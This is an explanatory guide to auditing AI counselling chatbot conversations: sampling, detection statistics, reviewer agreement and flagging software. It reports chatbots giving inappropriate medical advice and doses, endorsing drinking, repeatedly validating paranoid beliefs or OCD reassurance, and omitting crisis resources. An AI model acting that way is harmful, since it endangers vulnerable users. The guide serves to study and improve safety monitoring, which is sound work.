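# Tools for Auditing AI Counselling Conversations at Volume

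## What it means to audit AI counselling conversations

AI counselling systems are chatbots that people write or talk to about low mood, anxiety, loneliness and sometimes suicide. Developers built some of them for this purpose, such as Therabot, Woebot and Clare, and offer them through apps, health services or clinical trials. Others are general assistants such as ChatGPT, which many people use as a counsellor although nobody markets it as one. Older counselling chatbots gave prewritten replies, so a clinician could check all of them before release. Newer ones run on large language models, which compose each reply afresh. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* that designers cannot fully anticipate what such a system will write. Somebody therefore has to check the replies afterwards, but the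 larger systems produce far more conversations than clinicians can read.

An audit is a review of past conversations to find failures and estimate how often they occur. A conversation here means all the turns in one session between a user and the AI, and a turn is one message from either of them. Reviewers are clinicians or other trained people who read and label conversations. A failure is an AI response, or the lack of one, that reviewers judge unsafe or clinically wrong. For example, the chatbot might recommend a dose of a sedative, or continue discussing sleep hygiene after a user hints at suicide. Since reviewers cannot read everything, software usually screens the conversations first and adds flags, which mark turns or conversations that may need a reviewer.

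Under this definition, only the AI's responses can contain failures. If a user writes about wanting to die and the chatbot answers well, there is no failure. Discussions of the subject often confuse signs of risk in a user's messages with failures by the AI, because software that looks for risk mostly examines what users write.

The most obvious reason to audit is to find the particular conversations that went wrong, so that staff can contact the user where that is still possible. An audit should also estimate how often such failures happen, which a single bad transcript can't show. The operator must then act on the findings. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) lists changes that a health system might make after reviewing a patient-facing chatbot: revising the rules for handing conversations to a human, narrowing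 the topics the chatbot may discuss, increasing human oversight, and improving follow-up. To learn whether a change worked, the operator needs to measure the failure rate before and after it.

### Approval, alerts and simulated users

Three other safeguards closely resemble an audit, and published descriptions of "human oversight" often don't specify which of them a service has.

Auditing differs from approving each message before the user sees it. Poursoltan and colleagues call approval "human-in-the-loop", meaning that a person reviews what the AI has produced and decides whether and how to use it. Audits are a form of what they call "human-on-the-loop", in which the system acts without prior review and staff look at some of its actions afterwards. Unlike an audit, approval can stop a bad message before the user reads it, but it requires a human decision on every reply while the user waits.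 Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, report a two-week pilot in which 125 people had a median of 157 message exchanges each with the chatbot. If everyone had matched the median, approving the replies would have taken about 19,600 decisions. Poursoltan and colleagues doubt that such review is feasible at all for patient-facing chatbots, because no member of the clinical team is present in each conversation.

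Live crisis alerts work differently. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one. An adult user names a friend or relative in advance. When the monitoring software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may notify this person. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation, and if they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that includes none of the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour.

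The alert team also reads conversations after the fact, if only by minutes, but it must decide whether the user is in danger now, while an auditor asks whether the AI responded properly. The AI may have responded well in a conversation that rightly set off an alert, or badly in one that set off none. The alert team also sees only the conversations that the software flags. If the software misses a suicidal user, the team will never know, however well it judges the flagged cases. An audit can find such users if it includes some unflagged conversations.

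Developers also test their systems on simulated users before release. OpenAI scored its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and reported that the then new version of GPT-5 complied with the desired behaviour in 91% of them, against 77% for its predecessor. A year later, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported a newer company figure of roughly 99% for long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. OpenAI warns that the error rates in its 2025 tests do not represent average traffic, because it selected examples that were likely to provoke bad responses. The failure rate in real use could well be lower, since most conversations are easier than the test, but it could also be higher in situations that no test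 writer thought of.

Woebot is a small example of the second possibility. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, its developers tested the language-model version on up to 42 invented users before any real people used it. The criterion was that it must not give clinical advice, make diagnoses or use offensive language, and they saw no violations. In the trial, the researchers recorded four instances of undesired behaviour, including a message that endorsed being hungover after drinking. No serious harm followed. The criterion, as the review describes it, did not mention alcohol, and the researchers found the message because they were monitoring the exchanges with real participants.

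Simulation has an advantage over an audit because the tester knows the right answer beforehand. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers posed as teenagers and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, each with a linked parent account. They knew an alert should arrive each time, so they could count the failures, and no alerts arrived on those accounts. OpenAI disputes the method. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, the company replied that accounts may take hours to link and that most of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. The testers answered that they had linked some of the accounts long enough beforehand, and that notifications came only on accounts with weeks of conversation about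 sensitive topics. Whoever is right about the timing, a new account is a poor substitute for a real teenager's, and only real conversations can show how often the alerts fail on teenagers' own accounts.

### How rare the cases are

In its 2025 post, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the estimates were 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages, with some overlap between the groups.

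OpenAI called this an initial analysis and said the numbers might change materially as its methods matured. Its later posts on the subject have not replaced them. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives a count of more than 900 million weekly users but no new share, and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports only test results. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* still used the 0.15% share to estimate over 1.35 million people a week, if the count of 900 million users is accurate. Because the share dates from October 2025 and the user count from months later, the result is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

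A reviewer who needs five minutes per conversation and reads for 30 hours a week can review 360 conversations a week. Both numbers are assumptions, and optimistic ones for long conversations. At that rate, reading one conversation from each of 1.35 million people every week would take 3,750 full-time reviewers. Someone would first have to find those conversations among everything that 900 million people typed.

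The 0.15% figure may not carry over to a counselling service, partly because people mostly use ChatGPT for other things. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026) cite their earlier work on the same group of 527 people who signed up for Clare, a mental health chatbot that users can phone or text. Most reported elevated loneliness (86%), anxiety (69%) and depression (59%). These figures don't measure suicidal intent, but a service with such users should expect a higher share of risky conversations than a general assistant.

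The other caution is that the 0.15% figure measures how many people were at risk, not how well the AI treated them. OpenAI reported that undesired responses about self-harm and suicide in its actual traffic had fallen by an estimated 65%, but it did not publish the starting rate. A 65% reduction from one response in ten leaves about one in 29, while the same reduction from one in a thousand leaves about one in 2,900. Planning an audit requires knowing the current rate, which cannot be estimated even roughly from the published figures.

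### Four measures on 1,000 conversations

Whether software can find the rare bad conversation for reviewers depends on four quantities that people often confuse. The table below uses invented numbers and supposes that reviewers have read all 1,000 of a service's conversations and judged 20 to contain a failure.

| | Contains a failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
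| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all conversations that contain what one is looking for: 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the software flags. It flagged 18 of the 20, so sensitivity is 90%. The two it missed are false negatives.

Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that the software leaves alone, here 931 of 980, or 95%.

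Positive predictive value, the share of flagged conversations that are true cases, is 18 of 67, or 27%. Nearly three out of four flagged conversations that a reviewer reads therefore contain no failure, even though the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, which many people would call accurate.

This happens because the base rate is low. Harmless conversations outnumber bad ones 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among the harmless ones produces more flags than a high success rate among the bad ones. The problem gets worse quickly as the base rate drops. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a million messages would include 500 true cases, and the same imaginary software would flag 450 of them. It would also flag 5% of the other 999,500, which is 49,975 messages. Positive predictive value would fall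 below 1%, and a reviewer would read about 112 flagged messages for each true case. To get back to 27%, the software would need a specificity of almost 99.9%.

OpenAI makes the same argument in a footnote, using the computer science terms "precision" for positive predictive value and "recall" for sensitivity. It writes that catching a useful share of the unsafe conversations means tolerating some false positives, and compares this to testing for a rare disease.

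False positives can also inflate prevalence figures. Software with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag about 0.1% of messages, twice the 0.05% that OpenAI reports as the share with suicidal content. Counting flags would then give about three times the true figure. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can significantly affect numbers this low. But its post gives no error rates for the detector behind its estimates, so outsiders can't judge how much detection errors affect the 0.15% and 0.05% figures.

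The table also shows why finding failures and estimating their rate require reading different conversations. Reviewers with time for 67 conversations would find 18 failures by reading the flagged ones, but could expect to find only one or two by drawing 67 at random from the whole thousand. However, a manager who saw only the flagged conversations might conclude that 27% of the service's conversations go wrong, when the true figure is 2%. A random sample avoids this bias, although 67 conversations give only a very rough estimate.

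In practice, nobody has such a table, because nobody reads all 1,000 conversations. Reviewers read the flagged ones, which fills in only the top row and gives only the positive predictive value. Calculating sensitivity also requires the number of failures among the unflagged conversations, which reviewers had no reason to open.

The table treats the reviewers' judgement as "true", but reviewers make mistakes. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study from another part of medicine in which AI systems and people both extracted hospital quality measures from patient records. Where the two disagreed, the human was wrong in nearly half of the cases. Reading conversations for clinical failures is a different task, and probably a harder one to score, so the 18 and the 2 in the table should have some uncertainty even before anyone samples.

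### What services and trials have read

In most published studies, people read few or none of the conversations while the chatbot was in use. Olisaeloka and colleagues searched seven databases and search engines up to July 2025 and found 21 studies, from eleven countries, of language-model chatbots made for mental health. Only a handful had human oversight during use, and most of the others reported no human monitoring. Among those with oversight, Limbic Care was used in group therapy in the British National Health Service under clinicians' supervision, with constant monitoring for harmful responses. Trained counsellors supervised VCounselor's replies in real time, and moderators monitored Emohaa's conversations and reviewed flagged content.

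Monitoring for harm was even rarer. Two of the 21 studies reported a formal process for it, and none defined what would count as an adverse event for this kind of chatbot. The reviewers conclude that crises and safety failures "most likely went undetected". That seems fair though, as they note, commercial developers are under-represented in journals and may do work they do not publish. There are larger exercises, including an audit of 20,000 conversations with the counselling chatbot Ash.

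The most thorough reading of conversations in the review took place in the trial of Therabot, a chatbot trained on therapy dialogues that experts had written or selected. Clinicians supervised all of its responses. Staff stepped in thirteen times to correct the chatbot and give safety guidance, for example after it had offered inappropriate medical advice. The description suggests that staff made corrections after the chatbot had replied, which is closer to a very fast and complete audit than to approving responses in advance.

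The review does not report how many responses the clinicians read to find these thirteen, so readers cannot calculate a rate. Researchers also disagree about what the trial found. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot study of a chatbot for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) with students, describes the same Therabot trial as having had no adverse events. The most likely explanation is that one group counts bad medical advice as an adverse event and the other counts only harm to a participant. Without a written definition of failure, even careful readers can report different counts for the same trial.

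Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that reviewing every interaction could work outside a trial. They suggest that software should sort the conversations and pass those with elevated risk to human reviewers. Graupensperger and colleagues at Spring Health tried roughly this in late 2025, in a pilot of a chatbot the company is developing. A classifier, which the team had set to be highly sensitive, monitored all conversations for signs of harm to the user, to others or from others. Each flag alerted a clinician, who read the transcript within two hours and decided whether to phone the participant.

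Ten of the 125 participants (8.0%) each set off one alert. Five alerts concerned harm to self, two harm to others and three harm from others. None met the threshold for a phone call. The self-harm alerts, for example, came from people without suicidal thoughts who had written about death during a panic attack, the death of a loved one, or feeling like a burden.

This does not prove that the chatbot was safe or that the classifier was useless. The study had excluded everyone who reported thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks, so the base rate was about as low as the researchers could make it, and a sensitive classifier in such a group will produce mostly false alarms. Ten is also a very small number. Software with the 27% positive predictive value in the table above would still give ten false alarms in a row about 4% of the time. The safety results cover only the flagged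 transcripts. The pilot has no data on sensitivity, so it can't show whether any of the other 115 participants wrote something that the classifier should have caught. It also can't show whether the chatbot replied badly to anyone, because the clinicians were asked only whether to phone the participant.

The student pilot had even less evidence. Its therapists could monitor exchanges, and the software was meant to flag any mention of self-harm or abuse for immediate follow-up. It raised no alerts. But the therapists may not have read the exchanges they could monitor, and the absence of alerts could mean either that there was nothing to flag or that the software missed it.

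Closest to an audit in the sense used here is the study of Clare by Schäfer and colleagues at the Charité, the university hospital in Berlin, with data from November 2023 to April 2024. No clinician watched the conversations in real time. An automated system detected signs of risk, asked clarifying questions and pointed users to crisis services in their country. Separately, two members of the research team read anonymised transcripts twice a week. They were looking for missed risk, for inappropriate or clinically inaccurate responses, and for anything else that bore on safety, and what they found went into improving the system. (Olisaeloka and colleagues describe Clare as having human moderators who monitored conversations and reviewed flagged content. They may have had another study or another version of the service in view.)

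This is the right kind of reading because the two team members checked the detector as well as the chatbot. But the study did not formally evaluate false-positive or false-negative rates. Although the failures the readers noticed could help the developers repair the system, nobody else can tell how common such failures were. This is unfortunate because the team had already done the reading, which was the most laborious part. Selecting the sample by a fixed rule and counting true and false positives and negatives would have taken little more work.

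### What regulators ask for

Official demands for monitoring are stated in general terms. In the United States, the Digital Health Advisory Committee, which advises the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has considered mental health tools that use generative AI. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that it stressed safety monitoring once a product is on the market, definitions of adverse events that fit AI, and a way to reach a human in a crisis. The first two would address the gaps that their review found. However, the committee's recommendations are advisory, so developers do not have to follow them. In the European Union, the AI Act requires transparency and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in healthcare.

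Several American states have passed laws on the use of chatbots in clinical settings. California's newest chatbot law, Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI after his suicide. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. According to the L.A. Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), the law's requirements include crisis referrals, alerts to parents and age assurance. These govern what a service does before or during a conversation, so an operator could have all three in place without ever reading a finished conversation to see whether they had worked.

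## What counts as a risky turn, and how far reviewers agree

To count failures, reviewers need a rule for what to mark and how much text to read before marking it. Suppose a user writes that everyone would be better off without them, and the chatbot answers, "It's lovely how much you care about other people." The reply would look harmless on its own, but it is a failure because the chatbot should have asked about suicide or offered help.

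Reviewers who understand an exchange in the same way may still use a single box labelled "risky" differently. One may tick it because of the user's message and another because of the reply, while a third may leave it blank because the reply contains no bad advice.

### Harmful sentences and harmful omissions

*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes four checks on chatbot replies, defined by two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology. Two checks flag missing content: a crisis resource when the user is in crisis or talks about self-harm, and a referral to a licensed professional when the user's problems are at least moderately severe. The other two flag harmful content: a dose or instructions for a medication the reply names, and, in a conversation about self-harm or disordered eating, affirmation of the behaviour or a numeric target. Other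 schemes use more categories (the testing application ASTRA has eight), but the split between missing and harmful content is useful in any of them.

Reviewers need different information to judge each type of failure. They can spot a sedative dose from the reply alone. To decide whether leaving out a crisis number was a failure, they must first judge how much danger the user was in, so any disagreement about that danger also affects the failure count.

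Omissions also seem to be far more common, at least in simulations. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, asked psychologists to rate how two chatbots responded to simulated users at risk. Without extra safeguards, an estimated 31.5% of GPT-5-chat's responses and 63.9% of Qwen3.5-27B's were incomplete or too weak, while only 1.6% and 1.3% ignored, dismissed or encouraged the risk. A reviewer who looks only for shocking sentences would therefore miss nearly all the failures in this study. If the rating scale were used for an audit, I would put ignoring the risk and encouraging it in separate categories, because they probably need different fixes.

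### Four units of review

The smallest unit a reviewer can label is a turn, which is a single message from the user or the AI. The next is an exchange, which is a user's message together with the reply (some studies call this pair a turn). The larger units are the whole conversation and all of one user's conversations over several weeks. Three hard cases show what each unit adds.

| Unit | "This job is killing me" | "I took an overdose at nineteen" | The chatbot keeps agreeing that a user's colleagues are plotting |
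|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | Probably a figure of speech | No sign of whether the danger is over | One agreement may pass as sympathy |
| Exchange | Shows whether the chatbot asked what the user meant | Shows whether the chatbot asked about the present | Shows what the chatbot agreed with |
| Conversation | Shows the user's answer | Shows any current signs of risk | Shows repetition within a session |
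| Weeks | Shows whether the phrase returns in darker company | Shows whether the user keeps coming back to it | Shows repetition across sessions |

The surrounding conversation is usually enough to judge whether a metaphor or past event signals a current risk. The software that Areias and colleagues tested has a verification step that rules out hyperbole and reflective accounts of the past if nothing points to a current risk, but it does not treat a past event as safe or unsafe in itself. Sometimes even a full conversation provides too little context, as with a user of the chatbot Ash who had a private colour code.

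Validation is harder to judge because the same sentence can be good or bad depending on how often the chatbot has already said it. Telling someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) that the door is surely locked is kind the first time, but by the tenth time that evening the reassurance has become part of the compulsion. A reviewer who sees each exchange separately could reasonably pass all ten.

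### Does risk build over a conversation?

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint in JMIR Mental Health, Morrin (2026) argues for judging whole conversations. Clinicians report that a minority of users drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis, often with no single turning point. Some of the harm, such as lost sleep or withdrawal from other people, may occur without any overtly unsafe text. Yet most safety tests grade a reply at the end of a script of one or a few turns. Newer tests tend to stop at five turns, which is short enough for people to annotate reliably, but harmful spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges.

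Morrin therefore wants evaluators to treat the dialogue as the basic unit and to report how it develops: when the first warning sign appears, whether the chatbot challenges or confirms a doubtful belief, and whether its safety messages persist. Morrin also concedes that two people can write similar things in very different mental states, and that some of the patients at highest risk say the least. This limits every audit, because even a long dialogue won't reveal a danger that the user never mentions.

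This is an argument with examples rather than a study, and one of the examples gives mixed evidence. In a 40-turn test by OpenAI, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the conversation went on, but the October version was more stable. Developers may be able to fix this kind of decline. Harm from repetition is a separate problem, because a chatbot that behaves the same way on every turn can still reassure someone too often.

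Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, audited 810 simulated conversations. A language model played users with one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan. Each of the 30 simulated users talked to nine chatbots three times, with at most ten exchanges per conversation. An LLM judge, a language model that labels text against written criteria, scored every exchange from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour.

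Risk scores rose as the conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. The researchers found four typical patterns: conversations stayed at low risk, worsened gradually, turned bad soon after the first exchange and remained so, or got worse and then recovered. The researchers also replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Later replies scored lower for at least five exchanges, though only by an estimated 0.4 points. This gives reviewers some reason to record where a conversation first went wrong, as well as whether it did.

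The rise in risk comes partly from the study's design, because the simulated users had instructions to draw out failures and could end the conversation once they succeeded. Ten exchanges is also much shorter than the spirals that worry Morrin.

The judge scored each exchange without seeing the earlier ones, yet the average of these scores correlated at 0.87 with a separate score for the whole conversation, which complicates the trajectory argument. Scoring every exchange separately apparently caught most of what made a conversation bad. Both scores came from related models with the same criteria, so the correlation may overstate how well the method works. The result weakens the case for a separate conversation-level judgement more than it weakens the case for reading to the end.

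Longer units take reviewers more time. In the same study, 27 doctors rated isolated exchanges, and a typical session covered 16 of them in 22 minutes, or about 80 seconds each. At that pace, a conversation of eight exchanges would take 11 minutes and a spiral of 300 would take almost seven hours. Continuous reading may go faster, because the doctors had to start afresh with every exchange and also judged how realistic the user sounded. Even so, few services could read weeks of messages for more than a handful of users.

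Reviewers can disagree even about short texts, which might seem easier to label because there are fewer good and bad replies to weigh against each other. When pairs of doctors rated the same exchange, their ratings correlated at only 0.41. The intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the items, was 0.31. The lack of context may be one reason. Another may be the raters' background, since ten of the 27 gave a specialty and none of those was a psychiatrist.

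### The Sword Health study

Areias and colleagues, most of whom work for the health company Sword Health, measured how far reviewers agreed on individual turns and on whole conversations in the same material. They turned mental health narratives from a public dataset into 200 invented patient profiles, covering safe scenarios, self-harm and harm to others. A language model played these patients in conversation with GPT-5-chat or Qwen3.5-27B, with and without the company's safety software. This produced 662 conversations with 9,348 turns.

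Five licensed psychologists labelled the user's message at each turn as safe, a self-harm risk or a risk of harm to others, without knowing whether the software was on. All five read the conversations from 60 of the profiles, and three read each of the rest. If they found any risk in a conversation, they also rated how the chatbot had responded across it.

The researchers report two measures of agreement that correct for chance. Both equal 1 when agreement is perfect. For whole conversations, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79 and Gwet's AC1 was 0.80. For individual turns, alpha fell to 0.60 while AC1 rose to 0.88.

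Part of the fall in alpha comes from disagreement about when the risk starts. In most transcripts the psychologists placed the start at the same turn, but when they differed, they were 1.97 turns apart on average. If one psychologist marks everything from turn 6 and another everything from turn 8, they disagree about two turns but agree that the conversation contains a risk. So the objection that longer units are harder to label fails here, at least for the simple question of whether a risk is present. These two statistics don't measure whether psychologists would agree as well on the quality of the chatbot's whole response.

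The software first runs a small classifier on each user message and everything before it. Its developers tuned the classifier to miss as few risky messages as possible. A larger model then checks the flagged messages, mainly to remove false alarms. If it confirms the risk, the software gives the chatbot instructions for a safer reply. On a separate set of single prompts, this check raised specificity from 90% to 98% and lowered sensitivity by about one percentage point. On a set of Reddit posts, it raised specificity by less than two points.

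In the 400 conversations with the software switched on, it found 92% of those with a risk and correctly passed 85% of the safe ones. By turn, it found only 57% of the risky messages and correctly passed 96% of the safe ones. The detection rates differ because a conversation counts as found even if the software misses the first two risky messages and catches only the third. A reviewer who saw only the flagged turns would miss 43% of the risky messages.

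The software also first flagged a risk 1.9 turns later than the psychologists on average, although the median delay was zero. The comparison used the earliest mark by any psychologist, so some delay is likely even for software as good as a typical psychologist.

Accuracy did not drop measurably in longer conversations, but only 47 of the 400 conversations had 19 turns or more. With the software on, the estimated share of proper responses to risk rose from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat and from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen. The gain for GPT-5-chat is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 50 percentage points.

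The detection figures are not a direct guide to performance in a live service, because about three-quarters of the conversations (499 of 662) contained a risk. At a base rate of 2%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of only about 11%.

The other reason is that the researchers counted a case as true if even one psychologist marked it. They chose this rule to avoid missing danger, which is sensible for a safety system, but it produces more positives as more people read. If each reader wrongly marked 5% of safe conversations, independently of the others, three readers would together wrongly mark 14% of them, and five would wrongly mark 23%.

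### Why the statistics diverge when risk is rare

A simpler example helps explain why alpha fell and AC1 rose for the same labels. Two reviewers read the same 1,000 turns and each marks 50 as risky, but they have only 30 of those turns in common.

| | Reviewer B marks | Reviewer B does not mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A marks | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Reviewer A does not mark | 20 | 930 | 950 |
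| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They gave the same label to 960 turns, so raw agreement is 96%. All the chance-corrected statistics discussed here have the same form:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement coefficients differ in how they define chance agreement. Cohen's kappa, the best known, uses the agreement expected if each reviewer placed 50 marks at random. Both would mark a turn 0.05 × 0.05 of the time and both would leave it unmarked 0.95 × 0.95 of the time, for a total expected agreement of 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.58. Krippendorff's alpha, which also handles more than two reviewers and missing labels, gives almost the same value here.

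AC1 assumes much less chance agreement. With two categories, chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of turns that the reviewers mark. (*Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of how doctors read scans, gives the general formula.) Here p is 0.05, so chance agreement is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and AC1 is (0.96 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.96.

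Statisticians who prefer AC1 regard the low kappa as a paradox. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call the resulting kappa estimates biased. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, compared the two statistics using clinicians' diagnoses of personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, four pairs of raters agreed in 88% to 100% of cases. Kappa ranged from 0.565 to 1, and AC1 from 0.757 to 1. Gwet, who devised AC1 and co-wrote that paper, argues that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5. In the example above, the chance agreement used to calculate kappa is 0.905.

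For an audit, however, a high AC1 can be dangerously misleading. Suppose the two reviewers again mark 50 turns each but share none of them. Raw agreement is still 90%, because they both left 900 turns alone. Kappa drops to −0.05, slightly worse than chance, but AC1 is 0.89, which most readers would take as excellent. Readers can therefore learn little from the Sword Health study's turn-level AC1 of 0.88 without also seeing its alpha of 0.60.

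The verbal labels for agreement scores make this worse. Researchers often call a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", following a scale by Landis and Koch. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying that scale to AC1 or comparing AC1 with kappa, but the personality disorder paper does both.

Kappa also becomes unstable when reviewers mark few turns. If two reviewers each mark five turns out of 1,000 and have three in common, kappa is 0.60. If they have two in common, it is 0.40.

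Kappa also depends heavily on the base rate. If two reviewers each catch 90% of failures and wrongly mark 5% of harmless conversations, with independent errors, their kappa is about 0.63 when 75% of conversations contain a failure and about 0.23 when 2% do. Their error rates are the same in both sets, but most of their marks in the second are false alarms, and they rarely mark the same harmless conversations. A service that tests its reviewers on a training set full of crises should expect a much lower kappa on ordinary traffic.

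The table of counts is the most informative thing to publish. Anyone can calculate from it that when one reviewer marked a turn, the other did too 60% of the time, which is easier to understand than any of the coefficients.

### When clinicians disagree on principle

Better definitions can remove some disagreements. The two trainees in the study by Lyu and colleagues independently judged what the user's message called for in each of 94 items. They agreed on whether it called for a crisis resource in 80 of them, with a kappa of 0.589. One disagreement showed that the definition was unclear about whether "self-harm" included self-injury without suicidal intent. One trainee decided in writing that it did, and that disordered eating did not, and the team added a rule. That rule changed the outcome for 42 of 294 conversations in the team's software, though the software may have identified self-harm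 too readily.

The trainees agreed on 93 of 94 items when applying the medication rule. The rule is unusually concrete, which may have helped. But only five items were positive, so the result is fragile.

Other disagreements may not go away. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 single AI responses on eight five-point scales, after 90 minutes of joint training. The ICC for individual ratings ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40 for fair reliability. Responses about suicide, self-harm and hallucinations were among the most contested.

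Reviewers agreed least on whether the AI had made its limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague rated 4. In an interview, the stricter psychiatrist said that a high mark required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

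Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication, in which reviewers discuss a disagreement or a third person decides it, can settle such cases. One of the experts would have to give up a defensible clinical view, and there may be no correct answer. They also think longer training might only teach the experts to conform. I find these doubts convincing for the question of what a chatbot should say about its limits.

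It is less convincing for what the chatbot did say. Both psychiatrists could have ticked the same boxes for "states that it is an AI" and "suggests professional help" while disagreeing about whether that was adequate. The ICCs may also be low partly because most of the responses were of similar quality, which lowers the statistic.

### Label forms, double reading and adjudication

A form that follows from this evidence would ask about facts before it asks for a verdict, and would keep the user's message apart from the reply:

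- What risk does the user's message disclose, if any, and is it current, past, figurative or unclear?
- Does the reply contain something harmful? If so, which sentence?
- Is something missing that the written rules require?
- At which exchange did the AI first go wrong?
- Looking at the whole conversation, did the chatbot do harm by repetition?
- Does the reviewer need the user's earlier conversations to decide?

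Reviewers would read the whole conversation but attach most labels to individual exchanges. Their answers to the last question would limit the slow work of reading several weeks of conversations to the few users who need it. It makes sense to count two reviewers as agreeing if they place the start of the trouble within one or two exchanges of each other, since experienced psychologists differ by about that much.

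Double reading means that two people label the same conversation without seeing each other's answers. A random sample of ordinary size will contain too few failures to show whether reviewers agree on them. The service should therefore also double-read many flagged conversations, and publish the counts for the random and flagged conversations separately.

The rule a service uses to resolve disagreements between reviewers can change its reported failure rate more than a new version of the chatbot would. If the marks in the worked example were failures, the service could report a rate of 7% if it counts turns that either reviewer marked, 3% if it counts only turns that both marked, or 5% if it averages the two reviewers' rates. All three are valid, but a service that switches rules between audits will seem to have improved or deteriorated even if the chatbot's performance hasn't changed.

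Deferring to the senior person is quick, but it turns the labels into one person's opinion. Lyu and colleagues did this for 52 of their 94 items, then repeated their analysis with the other trainee's labels. No conclusion reversed, though one error rate changed by 9.8 percentage points.

It is safer to store both reviewers' original labels before anyone discusses them, and then find out why they differ. If one reviewer overlooked a sentence, they can correct the label. If the definition was unclear, the team should write a new rule and apply it to earlier conversations too. If the reviewers hold different clinical views, the team should report the failure rate under each view. When a user may still be in danger, the team should act as soon as one reviewer marks a turn as risky, without waiting to resolve the disagreement.

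## How software flags conversations for review

Once a service has written down what its reviewers should mark, software can apply similar criteria to choose what they read. The software gives a message, an exchange or a whole conversation a score or a yes-or-no label, and flags it if the score is above a threshold.

Most published software checks users' messages for signs of danger, so it won't flag a conversation in which a chatbot tells a calm user how much of a sedative to take.

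The main designs differ in how they derive a label from the text. The method also limits what they can show a reviewer who wants to know why the software flagged a conversation.

| Kind of flag | How it works | Reason it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Searches for listed words and phrases | The matching phrase |
| Trained classifier | Scores text using patterns from examples that people have labelled | A category and a score |
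| LLM judge | A language model applies written criteria | The criterion, and an explanation if the prompt asks for one |
| Clinician-written rules | Software establishes facts about the text, then applies fixed rules to them | The rule and the facts |
| Two-stage design | A cheap filter passes possible cases to a stricter check | Whatever the stricter check provides |

### Word lists and trained classifiers

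*Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a list of 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness" and "negative thoughts". Cerebral, an American online mental health care company, checked patients' messages to their human clinicians against this list. The software reduced each word to its base form before matching, so "ran" and "runs" both counted as "run".

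With a word list, a reviewer can see which phrase triggered a flag, and anyone can add a missing phrase. But the list catches only phrases someone thought to include. Cerebral's list missed messages containing "tired of being alive" and "not exist". Slang also causes misses. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) includes "unalive" and "13'ing" in its test messages as words for suicide, and few clinicians would think to list "13'ing". Word lists are also nearly useless for finding omissions in a chatbot's replies, unless the missing item has a fixed form, such as a crisis line number.

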